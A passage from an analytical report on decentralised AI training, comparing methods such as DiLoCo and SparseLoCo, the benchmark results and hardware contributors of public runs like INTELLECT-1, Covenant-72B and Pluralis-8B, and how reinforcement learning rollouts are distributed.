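The study's formulas leave a lot of room around that estimate. One of them describes all the DiLoCo runs together, for N parameters and M nodes:

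loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To keep the loss constant as the number of nodes (M) grows, the model size (N) has to grow as M^0.118. Larger models also train on more tokens, so compute rises with the square of N, or as M^0.236. Compared with a single node, 8 nodes need 1.6 times the compute and 10,000 need about 9 times.

Separate formulas for each number of nodes give the opposite result, implying that DiLoCo should overtake ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters on four nodes and about 10 billion on eight. The researchers trained models of both sizes, but not on eight nodes. On four nodes, DiLoCo's loss was 0.006 higher than ordinary training's at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters. The gap had stopped shrinking, perhaps because the researchers predicted the settings for the two largest models from smaller ones instead of tuning them.

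A network of 10,000 nodes would also leave each node with little text per step, about 6,300 tokens if the batch were as large as DeepSeek-V3's 63 million. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training does, which helps, but nobody has measured how large a batch it can tolerate. If each node were a cluster of GPUs, the same total computing power would need fewer nodes and the penalty would be smaller, but home computers could not benefit from that.

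Sarfi and colleagues tested more nodes, up to 32, with a 512-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens. Ordinary training with AdamW, a standard optimizer, reached a loss of 2.69. Their results for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo were as follows:

| Steps between synchronisations | Method | 8 nodes | 16 nodes | 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | DiLoCo | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| 15 | SparseLoCo, best setting | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
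| 15 | SparseLoCo, sending 1.56% of values | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| 50 | DiLoCo | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo, best setting | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 50 | SparseLoCo, sending 1.56% of values | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

SparseLoCo did best with eight nodes and 15 steps between synchronisations. Its loss came within 0.01 of ordinary training's, and each node sent about 2.8 gigabytes over the whole run, compared with 2,500 for ordinary training. It also beat DiLoCo, which sent every value. The researchers attribute this to the record of unsent changes, which they say does the job of DiLoCo's momentum. DeMo, Nous Research's method, compresses its messages heavily but sends one after every step. Its loss was higher, at 2.83, and it sent about 24 gigabytes.

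SparseLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo depends on how much each node sends. When nodes send 1.56 per cent of values, SparseLoCo still beats DiLoCo if they send every 15 steps, but does worse if they send every 50. The 72-billion-parameter run sent the same share every 30 steps, which falls between the two intervals in the table.

Both methods did worse with more nodes. With 32 nodes synchronising every 50 steps, SparseLoCo's best loss corresponds to about four times the compute under the Google formula, though this conversion is rough because the data differ. Epoch AI's sixfold estimate for 10,000 nodes would then be too low for small models that synchronise this rarely.

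The penalty is smaller for larger models. With 16 nodes and 50 steps, the same conversion gives a penalty of about 2.3 times the compute for the 512-million-parameter model, but only 1.2 times for a 2-billion-parameter model, whose loss was 2.36 against 2.34 for ordinary training. SparseLoCo also did well on a small mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. Its loss was 2.741, against 2.739 for ordinary training.

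### Slow and unreliable machines

All of these comparisons assume that the nodes are equally fast and finish every round. Avraham and colleagues tested training without those conditions, using a model of about 1 billion parameters in four stages with up to 16 machines each. They slowed some machines' connections until the fastest machines were processing about ten times as much text as the slowest. They also had machines join and leave about 87 times each. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal machines and no departures. The test supports the claim that training can tolerate 10:1 differences in the amount of work done, but all the machines had the same type of GPU.

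In another run, the researchers deliberately made some machines time out or disconnect. The loss almost stopped falling while fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected machines completed each round of averaging, and it started falling again once the faulty machines were gone. Pluralis now removes any machine that fails two rounds out of three. The 85 per cent threshold comes from a single run with a changing mix of failures, so it may not hold for other models or networks.

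Even the route a batch takes through the machines can affect training. When a batch went out through one set of machines and returned through another, their slightly different copies of the model gave inconsistent gradients. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher than in a run that used the same machines both ways. This is far more than most of the penalties in the table, but Pluralis could avoid it simply by recording each batch's route.

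In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) of Spheroid Labs propose removing much of the dependence between machines. They divide a model into blocks and give each block its own task of recovering the correct text from a version obscured by a certain amount of random noise. A machine can then train its block without waiting for gradients from the others. A small model that predicts text byte by byte reached a loss of 1.36 with this method, compared with about 1.32 with ordinary training.

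Toth and Oprisa also simulated unreliable networks on a single GPU. When 86 per cent of updates arrived before the deadline, the loss was almost the same as with full participation, 1.913 compared with 1.910, but the simulated run took nearly five times as long. They conclude that quality drops sharply below about 60 per cent participation, but their figures are less clear-cut, since one simulated network with 22 per cent participation did better than another with 50 per cent. As in Pluralis's test, losing machines did a lot of harm only when many dropped out, and the share that training can tolerate losing seems to depend on the method and the network.

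### Beyond the tested sizes

The largest model in these matched comparisons with ordinary training is Google's, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, training took 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of what INTELLECT-1 used, and it ran on at most four nodes. A direct test at frontier scale would require training a frontier model twice. Even the 72-billion-parameter model has no exact centrally trained counterpart, which Sarfi and colleagues attribute to cost and logistics.

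Epoch AI is optimistic about larger runs because methods can be combined. It calculates that adding 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of the values would let INTELLECT-1's approach train a model eight times larger over the same connections, with 64 times the compute. This calculation concerns bandwidth, where the savings multiply, but the losses in quality may also compound. When Sarfi and colleagues synchronised only every 250 steps and trained on twice the usual amount of text, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.73 when sending half of all values and 2.97 when sending 3 per cent, compared with 2.77 for DiLoCo.

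Frontier developers also train for much longer, relative to model size, than most of these experiments did. Charles and colleagues trained on up to 16 times the usual number of tokens and found that DiLoCo kept pace with ordinary training, but they tested only small models and no more than four nodes.

Some problems appear only late in a long run. The loss of the 72-billion-parameter model began to level off after about 110,000 steps, and Lidin and colleagues had to reduce α, the size of each shared update, from 1 to 0.65. The 512-million-parameter runs in the table lasted only about 2,400 steps.

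## What the public pretraining runs produced

Four public runs have each used more training compute than Google's largest matched experiment. None has an identical model trained in a datacenter for comparison, so the evidence on quality comes from similar models by other developers and, for Pluralis, from a partial reference run.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 from 10 October to 22 November 2024, using up to eight datacenters on three continents, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). Nous Research followed in 2025 with Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on its Psyche network. Covenant AI started Covenant-72B on 12 September 2025 and aimed for at least 1.2 trillion tokens, as Templar's *Checkpoint One* announced. The run ended at about 1.1 trillion tokens after 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about three months of training. Pluralis-8B ran from 14 May to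 23 June 2026.

Lidin and colleagues gave the first three models the same seven multiple-choice tests as three centrally trained models, without showing them worked examples. The best known, MMLU, has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The others cover school science and common sense. Guessing on all seven would average about 32 per cent.

The last column of the table is the simple mean of the seven scores. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule, except for Pluralis-8B, where Pluralis published its own measurement.

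| Model | Where and when trained | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Mean of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, Oct–Nov 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| Consilience | Internet, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, from Sept 2025 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 69.6 |
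| Pluralis-8B | Internet, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | not reported | not reported |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Datacenter, 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| K2 | Datacenter, 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Datacenter, 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 71.3 |

For Pluralis-8B, the 6ND rule would give 2.6 × 10²² FLOP based on the 8.6 billion parameters that the run trained. The model's compressed layers stand in for an ordinary model of about 12 billion parameters, and using that count would give 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. The published measurement lies between these two estimates.

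### Models with similar training compute

The closest match for Covenant-72B is K2, from the open-source project LLM360, which was trained with about 14 per cent more compute. Their average scores are almost the same, with Covenant-72B ahead on three tests and K2 on four. LLaMA-2-70B was trained with 75 per cent more compute than Covenant-72B and beats it on five of the seven tests. Most of the differences are small, and all three models perform roughly as expected for their compute. Any performance lost to pooled training was too small to put Covenant-72B well behind comparable models.

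Covenant-72B compares better on MMLU alone, where it beats both rivals. That lead came from the last 1.3 per cent of its training. For the final 14.2 billion tokens, Covenant AI switched from ordinary web text to a mixture that was more than a quarter instructions and answers, with the rest made up of synthetic text, code, mathematics and some of the original web pages. This raised the MMLU score from 62.5, which was below both rivals, to 67.1. The HellaSwag score, which measures how well a model picks the sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 81.4 to 80.6.

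Any developer could have made the same switch in a datacenter. Lidin and colleagues suggest that their model trails on tests such as HellaSwag because of differences in data and training recipe rather than the network. That may be right, but the same differences could also explain why it leads on MMLU. Covenant AI also had web text filtered with newer methods than Meta had in 2023, and the better text may have hidden some loss of quality from pooled training.

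The fine-tuned chat versions are even harder to interpret. K2-Chat beats Covenant-72B-Chat on nine of 13 tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scores 79.0 to Covenant's 63.9. Covenant-72B-Chat is well ahead at following precise instructions (64.7 to 45.5) and somewhat ahead on harder competition mathematics. But Covenant AI did this fine-tuning separately, after the pooled run had finished, so these scores depend heavily on what each developer chose to teach its model at the end.

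INTELLECT-1's training compute was halfway between that of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, two models from early 2023 that Meta trained on 1 trillion tokens each. In Prime Intellect's own tests, which usually gave the models some worked examples first, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 on MMLU, compared with 35.1 for LLaMA-7B and 46.9 for LLaMA-13B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, it scored 52.1, compared with 50.4 and 56.1. On HellaSwag, it scored 72.3, below both LLaMA-7B (78.2) and LLaMA-13B (81.1).

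INTELLECT-1 therefore scored below the midpoint on all three tests, even though its training text was newer. This is weak evidence that pooled training made the model worse, because a fifth of that text was program code, which does not help on these tests, and Meta may have had a better training recipe.

Epoch AI found that INTELLECT-1 was about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, but the Qwen model specializes in programming, so a rating that draws on general tests may understate its ability. The comparison is still informative about cost, because the much smaller Qwen model is far cheaper to run. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how useful they are to someone with an ordinary laptop.

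INTELLECT-1's fine-tuned version did much better, scoring 49.9 on MMLU and improving from 8.1 to 38.6 on GSM8K. Prime Intellect achieved this partly by training the model to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained in a datacenter.

### Why Consilience did badly

Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and scored lower on all seven tests. Its 24.2 on MMLU is no better than guessing, but it had learned something about language, since it scored 63.7 on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25. Chance-level MMLU scores were common among early open models. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* lists the centrally trained Falcon-7B at 26.2 after 1.5 trillion tokens. But Falcon-7B used less than a quarter of Consilience's compute.

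The compression method could account for part of the shortfall. Consilience used DeMo, which had a higher loss in the matched test of small models. By the Google formula, that difference is equivalent to losing about two-thirds of the compute, though this is a rough conversion from a much smaller model. But even a third of Consilience's compute is more than LLaMA-2-7B had, and LLaMA-2-7B did better on every test.

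The training text may also have lowered the scores. Nous combined general web pages with web pages in many other languages and a large collection of program code, but all seven tests are in English and none involves programming. A better mixture of text near the end of training might also have helped, as it did for Covenant-72B on MMLU. The effects of these causes can't be separated using the scores alone.

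Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience an "initial training run on testnet" (a trial version of the network). Nous said the run had shown that training at this size was possible over internet connections, but did not present the model as a success in quality. It then announced that it was "moving from provability to performance" and would train several new models in parallel.

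By October 2025, the Psyche Foundation had listed newer models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Each had 4 billion parameters, a tenth of Consilience's size. Their names refer to different combinations of well-known text collections, which suggests that Nous was testing what to train on before attempting another large run.

Nous later ran a better comparison using Hermes 4.3, training the model once centrally and once on 24 Psyche nodes. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche run was stable throughout and averaged 144,000 tokens a second. But the Hermes models are fine-tuned versions of models that other companies pretrained, so the experiment only helps show whether a pooled network can do the later stages of training. Consilience remains Nous's largest attempt at pretraining.

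### Pluralis-8B and its reference run

Of the four developers, only Pluralis trained a centralised reference model alongside its public run. Both used the same compression and averaging, so the gap between their loss curves reflects only the effect of using unreliable, scattered machines. Avraham and colleagues report that the reference did slightly better, but the curves stayed close.

However, the reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, while the public run continued to 60,000. The most serious disturbance came at around step 40,000, when a large group of contributors left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. That is encouraging, especially as Prime Intellect had gone back to an earlier saved copy of INTELLECT-1 after losing four of its 12 nodes together. But without a reference curve for that part of the run, it is impossible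 to tell whether Pluralis-8B's loss returned to the level it would otherwise have reached.

Its final loss of 2.41 is also hard to compare with other models' losses, because loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. The run also stopped partway through its learning-rate schedule. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, almost to zero by the end of training, and this usually brings a final improvement. Pluralis had planned the reduction over 154,900 steps, enough for one pass through the 1.3-trillion-token dataset, but the run stopped at step 60,000, when the learning rate was still above 60 per cent of its peak. The same compute with a shorter schedule would probably have produced a better model.

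Benchmark scores would make it easier to compare Pluralis-8B with other models, but the space for them on Avraham and colleagues' public dashboard was empty in May, and their later paper reports only the loss. They say they wanted to show that the system matches ordinary training, not to produce a state-of-the-art model. Loss is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether anyone would want to use the model.

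### How much work the hardware did

A network can train a good model and still waste much of its hardware's capacity. The headline figure for Pluralis-8B is 63 per cent of a centralised cluster's efficiency, based on 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of rated GPU capacity, against 6.74 for the cluster. The cluster figure comes from a single server with eight H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, a similar but not identical model. The GPUs in the public run did useful arithmetic at 24 per cent of their rated speed, against 40 per cent for the H100s, which gives a similar ratio of 60 per cent.

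Much of the shortfall arose in the five middle stages of the model, which contributors helped to run. GPUs there were busy about 46 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent in the first and last stages, which Pluralis ran alone. Part of the idle time was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more machines in the middle stages than it needed so that the others would not slow down if a few left.

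INTELLECT-1 lost less of its output to communication, about a sixth. Its GPUs reached 43.3 per cent of their rated speed without communication and 36.0 per cent when the nodes spanned three continents. Most of that loss came from the distance between nodes. After every 38 minutes of training, synchronisation typically took 103 seconds among nodes in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included and 469 seconds with Asia as well.

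Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B's nodes were computing 94.5 per cent of the time. This can't be compared directly with the much lower figures for the other two runs. The organisers gave every node a fixed window of 20 minutes for its 30 steps, and the figure counts the whole window as computing time, even if a node finished early and waited.

The settings of the Covenant-72B run suggest that each node's eight B200s did useful arithmetic at about a quarter of their rated speed. In each window, a node processed 30 batches of 192 sequences, with 2,048 tokens in each sequence, or 11.8 million tokens. At 6 × 72.7 billion operations per token, that is 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, compared with a rated speed of about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. By this measure, Covenant-72B was no more efficient than Pluralis-8B, although its machines were much faster.

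### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest pooled pretraining run. The Block reported that Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after publishing it. Pluralis-8B used about a sixteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B. It is Pluralis's second public run and is not much larger than the first, a volunteer run called Node0 with 7.5 billion parameters.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest pooled runs. Epoch put those runs at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The 1,000-fold gap fits only the top of that range, which implies roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. On that basis, Grok 4 used about 1,250 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, 10,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1 and nearly 20,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

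The gap has probably widened since then. If frontier runs have kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate Epoch reported, the largest would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, more than 10,000 times the compute used for Covenant-72B. A developer could have fallen below this projection if it found a way to improve its models with less compute.

Epoch also compared the networks' speed with that of a frontier datacenter, but its figure for Templar looks about ten times too high. It put Templar, which was then training Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the datacenter. But 20 nodes at 4.3 × 10¹⁵ each total only 8.6 × 10¹⁶, so Epoch may have made an error in the exponent. With the lower figure, the datacenter was about 3,500 times faster.

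Test scores show the same gap less clearly because MMLU has a ceiling. Leading models have scored around 90 on it for years, and their developers have moved to harder tests. Open-weight models are not far below that. Wizwand's *Multitask Language Understanding on MMLU* collects published results, and in February 2026 a second Wizwand list gave Trinity Large Preview, an open-weight model from the American company Arcee AI, a score of 87.2. Covenant-72B's chat version scored 67.4. Testing conditions vary between papers, but not enough to explain a difference of about 20 points.

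The models differ more on harder tests. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. INTELLECT-1 scored 26.1%, about what guessing would give, while the best models of late 2025 scored around 90%. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests, INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Clark described Covenant-72B as the kind of model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but might find "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

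Slow connections explain very little of this gap. Even if pooled training wasted five-sixths of its compute, as Epoch projected for a network of 10,000 nodes, removing that waste would make a run only six times as effective. Grok 4 had more than 1,000 times the compute of the largest pooled run. A method that nearly matches a datacenter at equal compute can still produce a model that is years behind if the network supplies a thousandth of the compute.

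Smaller open models are easier to match. Wizwand's first list gives MMLU scores of 73.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and 63.9 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both from an experiment that had slightly lowered them. Covenant-72B scored 67.1, between the two. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained the Qwen model on about 36 trillion, so by the 6ND rule they took about 1.5 and 3.6 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. A pooled run could plausibly reach those amounts. But both models have about a ninth as many parameters as Covenant-72B, so they need about a ninth of the arithmetic per token generated, and each fits on an ordinary gaming card.

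## Who supplied the computers

Critics suspect that the crowd behind these runs is really a set of datacenter servers. Testing this means asking where each machine was, who owned it and who paid for its time. For a gaming PC at home, the answer to all three is usually one household, while a rented cloud server involves both the renter and the cloud company.

Different versions of the objection depend on different facts. Brukhman's claim that recent runs took place outside corporate datacenters is false if the machines were in one, no matter who paid for them. A critic who says that pooled training leaves a few large companies in control of the hardware has to show that those companies owned it. A critic who dismisses a run as the organiser's own cluster spread over several sites has to show that the organiser paid for most of it. If participants rented their machines, the run did not use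 idle computers, because those servers were already for hire.

The three best-documented runs differ widely in what they asked of participants:

| Run | Who could join | Hardware per node | Nodes at one time | Total over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 8 H100s | Up to 14 | 30 compute providers |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with the hardware | At least 8 B200s | 16.9 contributing on average | At least 70 registered IDs |
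| Pluralis-8B | Anyone with an accepted GPU | 1 GPU with at least 24 GB | About 60, plus 44 run by Pluralis | 330 contributor nodes, 176 operators |

These crowds are not much larger than earlier ones. In 2021, 40 volunteers with 91 devices trained the Bengali model sahajBERT in eight days (BigDATAwire, 2021). The later runs used far more computing power mainly because each participant supplied much more powerful machines.

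### INTELLECT-1 and the Nous runs

INTELLECT-1 was trained on H100s in datacenters, with 112 in use at the peak. Prime Intellect's technical report credits 30 independent compute providers, so more parties owned or paid for the GPUs than in an ordinary cluster.

Members of the public had a smaller part. They had to rent H100s through Prime Intellect for about $20 an hour, according to Tom's Guide, so staying for all six weeks would have cost about $20,000. The rented-GPU objection applies fully to this part of the run. These supporters were giving money, since Prime Intellect could have taken a donation and rented the same servers itself.

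Nous Research trained a 15-billion-parameter model on scattered machines before it started Consilience. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* described a public website that showed a map of the machines' locations and test results as training went on. The map is good evidence that the training crossed long distances, but it doesn't show whether a machine was in a bedroom or a cloud company's server hall. Lidin and colleagues class Consilience as whitelisted, like INTELLECT-1, so Nous chose who took part.

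### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI did not approve participants in advance, but the hardware requirement greatly limited who could take part. Eight B200s can draw about 8 kilowatts without the rest of the server, which exceeds the capacity of four standard American household circuits. Such a machine is by far most likely to be in a datacenter.

Who owned the servers and who paid for them is harder to infer. Servers of this kind cost several hundred thousand dollars each, and cloud companies rent them by the hour, so a participant who might stay only a few weeks would probably rent. A small cloud company with unsold capacity could also have joined with its own machines. The objection about location is therefore strong for Covenant-72B, but the one about a few big owners remains unproven.

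The number of participants is uncertain too. Covenant AI counted at least 70 IDs on the Bittensor blockchain whose work entered the model. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an ID can change owners without changing the count. But the count could also be too high if one person or company registered several IDs.

In an average round, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs used. At eight GPUs per peer, about 135 GPUs contributed and the work of another 60 was left out. The researchers intended some surplus, so that a replacement was ready whenever a peer dropped out, but participation still fell below what the schedule required. Towards the middle of the run, they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps, because with so few peers the model needed more steps to get through its planned text.

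### Pluralis-8B's contributors

Pluralis made the most serious attempt to answer the objection. It chose to admit only consumer and workstation cards, apart from the L40S, though Avraham and colleagues say it could technically use more powerful ones.

A contributor needed a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Each machine needed this much RAM because it kept the optimizer's records there to free space on the GPU. Most gaming PCs have 16 or 32 gigabytes of RAM, so a household with a suitable GPU would often not have qualified.

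The admitted machines had a median of 504 gigabytes of memory, whereas gaming motherboards generally accept at most 192 or 256. At least half of the nodes must therefore have been in servers or large workstations. Workstation cards and the L40S made up only 45 per cent of nodes, so some of the RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards must have been in such machines too. Avraham and colleagues found that memory varied largely independently of card type, which suggests that many of the gaming cards were in servers or large workstations.

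The most likely explanation is that contributors used servers with several gaming cards, a common product on GPU rental marketplaces. Each node was a single GPU, so one server with eight cards could appear as eight nodes that all reported the same large memory. The 330 nodes came from only 208 network addresses, which fits this explanation. But a university laboratory or an enthusiast with a large workstation could produce similar figures, and the figures don't show who was paying.

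The L40S is a clearer case. It has no fan and relies on a server's airflow, so these cards were almost certainly in server racks. They made up 22 per cent of all the nodes that ever took part, but their share of those online rose from 29 per cent in late May to 35 per cent in late June, so an L40S node must have stayed online about one and a half to two times as long as the others. It also processed 108 batches a minute, compared with about 80 for the average contributor. By these figures, L40S nodes did roughly 40 per cent of the contributors' work.

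Over the same month, the RTX 4090's share of the machines online fell from 32 to 9 per cent, while the newer RTX 5090's share rose from 17 to 31 per cent. The combined share of these two gaming cards fell from about half to two-fifths.

The machines with the longest network delays, which looked most like home computers, contributed least. They processed 58 batches a minute, compared with 98 for those with the shortest delays. About half of the nodes with delays under 20 milliseconds used L40S cards, and none of those above 60 did, so Avraham and colleagues warn that the effect of the delay cannot be separated from that of the card.

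Contributors also did not always come and go independently. The researchers suggest that an operator's decision to withdraw, an outage at a compute provider or a network fault may have caused the mass departure around step 40,000. In the first two cases, many nodes would have shared an owner or a compute provider.

Pluralis recorded the network address of every client, and public registries show whether an address belongs to a home internet provider or a hosting company. Pluralis could use these records to show whether most of the machines were in homes or data centers, but not who paid for any that were rented.

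### The share of the work Pluralis did itself

Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, on cloud machines, and kept four of its own nodes in each of the five middle stages.

Pluralis's 24 nodes in the first and last stages were rated at about 12,100 trillion operations per second in total, or 504 trillion each, the same as an RTX PRO 6000, the fastest card admitted. The whole network was rated at 39,700 trillion. If Pluralis used equally fast cards for its 20 nodes in the middle stages, it supplied about 56 per cent of the network's rated computing power.

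Pluralis's share of the work actually done was probably similar. The first and last stages held 12 of the model's 32 layers, as well as the computationally heavy final step of scoring every possible next token. Multiplying each stage's rating by how fully it was used gives those two stages about 44 per cent of all the useful arithmetic. The middle stages had about 80 nodes, and if Pluralis's 20 did a quarter of the work there, the company's total comes to 58 per cent. Contributors would then have done about 42 per cent while the run was open to them, and less over the whole run, because Pluralis trained alone for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps.

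The other machines also depended on the company's, which did all the averaging that kept copies of the model in sync. This was so that an unreliable contributor could not ruin a round by leaving partway through. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they want to remove that requirement later.

However, Pluralis's own share would have fallen if it had admitted more outside nodes at a time. The latest version of its compression makes the first stage about as light as a middle one, which could let contributors run that stage. The final step is also a smaller part of the total work in larger models.

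However, admitting more people slowed parts of the system. The nodes find one another through a directory spread across their machines. Once outsiders joined, Pluralis's own nodes waited nine to ten times as long for a lookup, and averaging in the middle stages took up to eight times as long. Training continued because lookups and averaging ran in the background, but the run provides no direct evidence of how several hundred simultaneous contributors would have affected it.

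Pluralis counted 612 clients, by network address, that applied during the run, and it admitted 208. The clients sent 3.3 million requests to join, and 89 per cent of the rejected requests arrived when the run was full. Admitted clients typically waited 5.8 hours, and half of them later rejoined. The 404 that never got in were mostly less persistent. Half stopped trying within 8 minutes, and a quarter stopped after a single request. The number of willing contributors was therefore well above 208 but probably well below 612.

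### How a run decides whose work to use

A whitelist is the simplest method. The organiser knows every participant and can hold them responsible, so the software needs fewer defences against sabotage. However, anyone who wants to take part needs the organiser's approval.

Pluralis's Authorizer replaces personal approval with checks on the machine, including whether other nodes can reach it. The applicant must also log in, so Pluralis can bar a person as well as a computer. Successful applicants download their part of the model while they wait in a queue.

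The Authorizer then issues a signed digital credential with an expiry date. When two nodes connect, each checks the other's signature, so the Authorizer does not have to oversee every exchange. Pluralis can change the hardware requirements and the number of places during a run.

Covenant AI's system, Gauntlet, examines the work instead. In each round, a program called a validator takes some of the submitted updates and tries them on small samples of text. The main measure is

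LossScore = loss before the update − loss after the update

so an update that improves the model's predictions gets a positive score. The validator has time to test only some peers on a little text each time, which makes any one score unreliable. It therefore keeps a running ranking, using a rating method designed for multiplayer games. It also makes quick checks on every peer, for instance that its copy of the model matches the shared one.

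Gauntlet checks for copying by comparing how much a peer's update helps on the text that peer was assigned and on randomly chosen text. Honest training should help most on the assigned text. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.004 on the assigned text and by 0.005 on the random text. The peer has probably trained on something else or copied another peer's update, so Gauntlet gives the peer a negative score. Gauntlet also rescales the updates it accepts so that no peer can dominate the average by sending enormous numbers.

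These tests don't identify where a machine is or who owns it. A rented server and a privately owned one receive the same score for the same update, and one owner can run several peers as long as each does its own work. Gauntlet makes participation open in the sense that matters to Lidin and colleagues, since strangers can join without permission, but it was not built to ensure that they are numerous or independent of the cloud companies. The run itself relied on one such company, Cloudflare, whose storage all peers used to exchange updates.

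### CrowdGPT and the home computer

CrowdGPT comes closest to the popular idea of people training a model together on their own PCs. Participants install a program that downloads the Crowd-v1 model and trains it jointly with the other participants. The model's starting values come from a fixed procedure, and CrowdGPT publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that participants can confirm they have the same model.

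Crowd-v1 has 657,787,392 parameters, the exact total of the layer sizes listed in its description. One line of the description gives about 502 million instead. That figure is probably left over from an earlier version, because it would fit the same design with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens rather than the current 151,669. The released weights are still random, so the model has no test scores to compare with those of other runs.

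Each client downloads the whole model's parameters in a single file, which suggests data parallelism. The model is small enough to make this practical at home. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer state, training takes about 10.5 gigabytes of memory plus some working space, which many gaming graphics cards have. The file was downloaded 712 times in one month, but this is a poor estimate of the number of contributors, since some people may have downloaded it more than once or never started training.

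Crowd-v1 is small enough for home computers to help train it, but this also means the project hardly needs them. A common rule of thumb is that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which for Crowd-v1 is 13 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/9,000 of what Covenant-72B used. One rented H100 could do it in a day and a half.

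## Reinforcement learning as an easier task to distribute

Pretraining is hard to do on home computers because each one has to store gradients as well as the model and stay synchronised with strangers' machines. In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine that only generates rollouts doesn't have to do either. When Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-2 in April 2025, it argued that RL for reasoning models was even better suited to decentralised training than pretraining was.

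### One cycle, step by step

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle centred on a trusted cluster. The cluster holds the newest version of the model and sends it to relay servers, which pass it on to contributors in pieces. Delivery took 14 minutes on average.

Each contributor's machine then attempts mathematics and programming problems. A formula based on the machine's address and the current step picks the problems, so nobody can choose easy ones. The machine also scores each attempt, giving 1 for a correct answer or a program that passes every test and 0 for anything else, minus a penalty for straying from a requested length.

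Prime Intellect's validators check the results. As a machine generates text, it saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Contributors who fail the check lose their place in the run. But the published checks on scores confirm only that a number is in the allowed range, so they might miss a machine that marked a wrong answer as right.

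The cluster then compares the attempts at each problem. In the simplest version of the method, an attempt with score Sᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = Sᵢ − average score of all attempts at the same problem

INTELLECT-2 used 16 attempts per problem. If 4 of them are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, and the update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model. Prime Intellect discarded such groups and had contributors keep generating until it had a full batch of 4,096 useful attempts.

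Only the last step needs datacenter links:

| Step | What crosses the network | Fast links needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting the weights | 62 GB to every contributor | No, but a slow download makes the rollouts older |
| Generating rollouts | Nothing between contributors | No |
| Scoring and checking | Finished text and fingerprints | No |
| Updating the model | Weights and gradients, constantly, among the cluster's GPUs | Yes |

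Uploads are far smaller than the broadcast. At 4 bytes per token, 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens come to about 160 megabytes across all contributors. This imbalance suits home connections, which usually download much faster than they upload.

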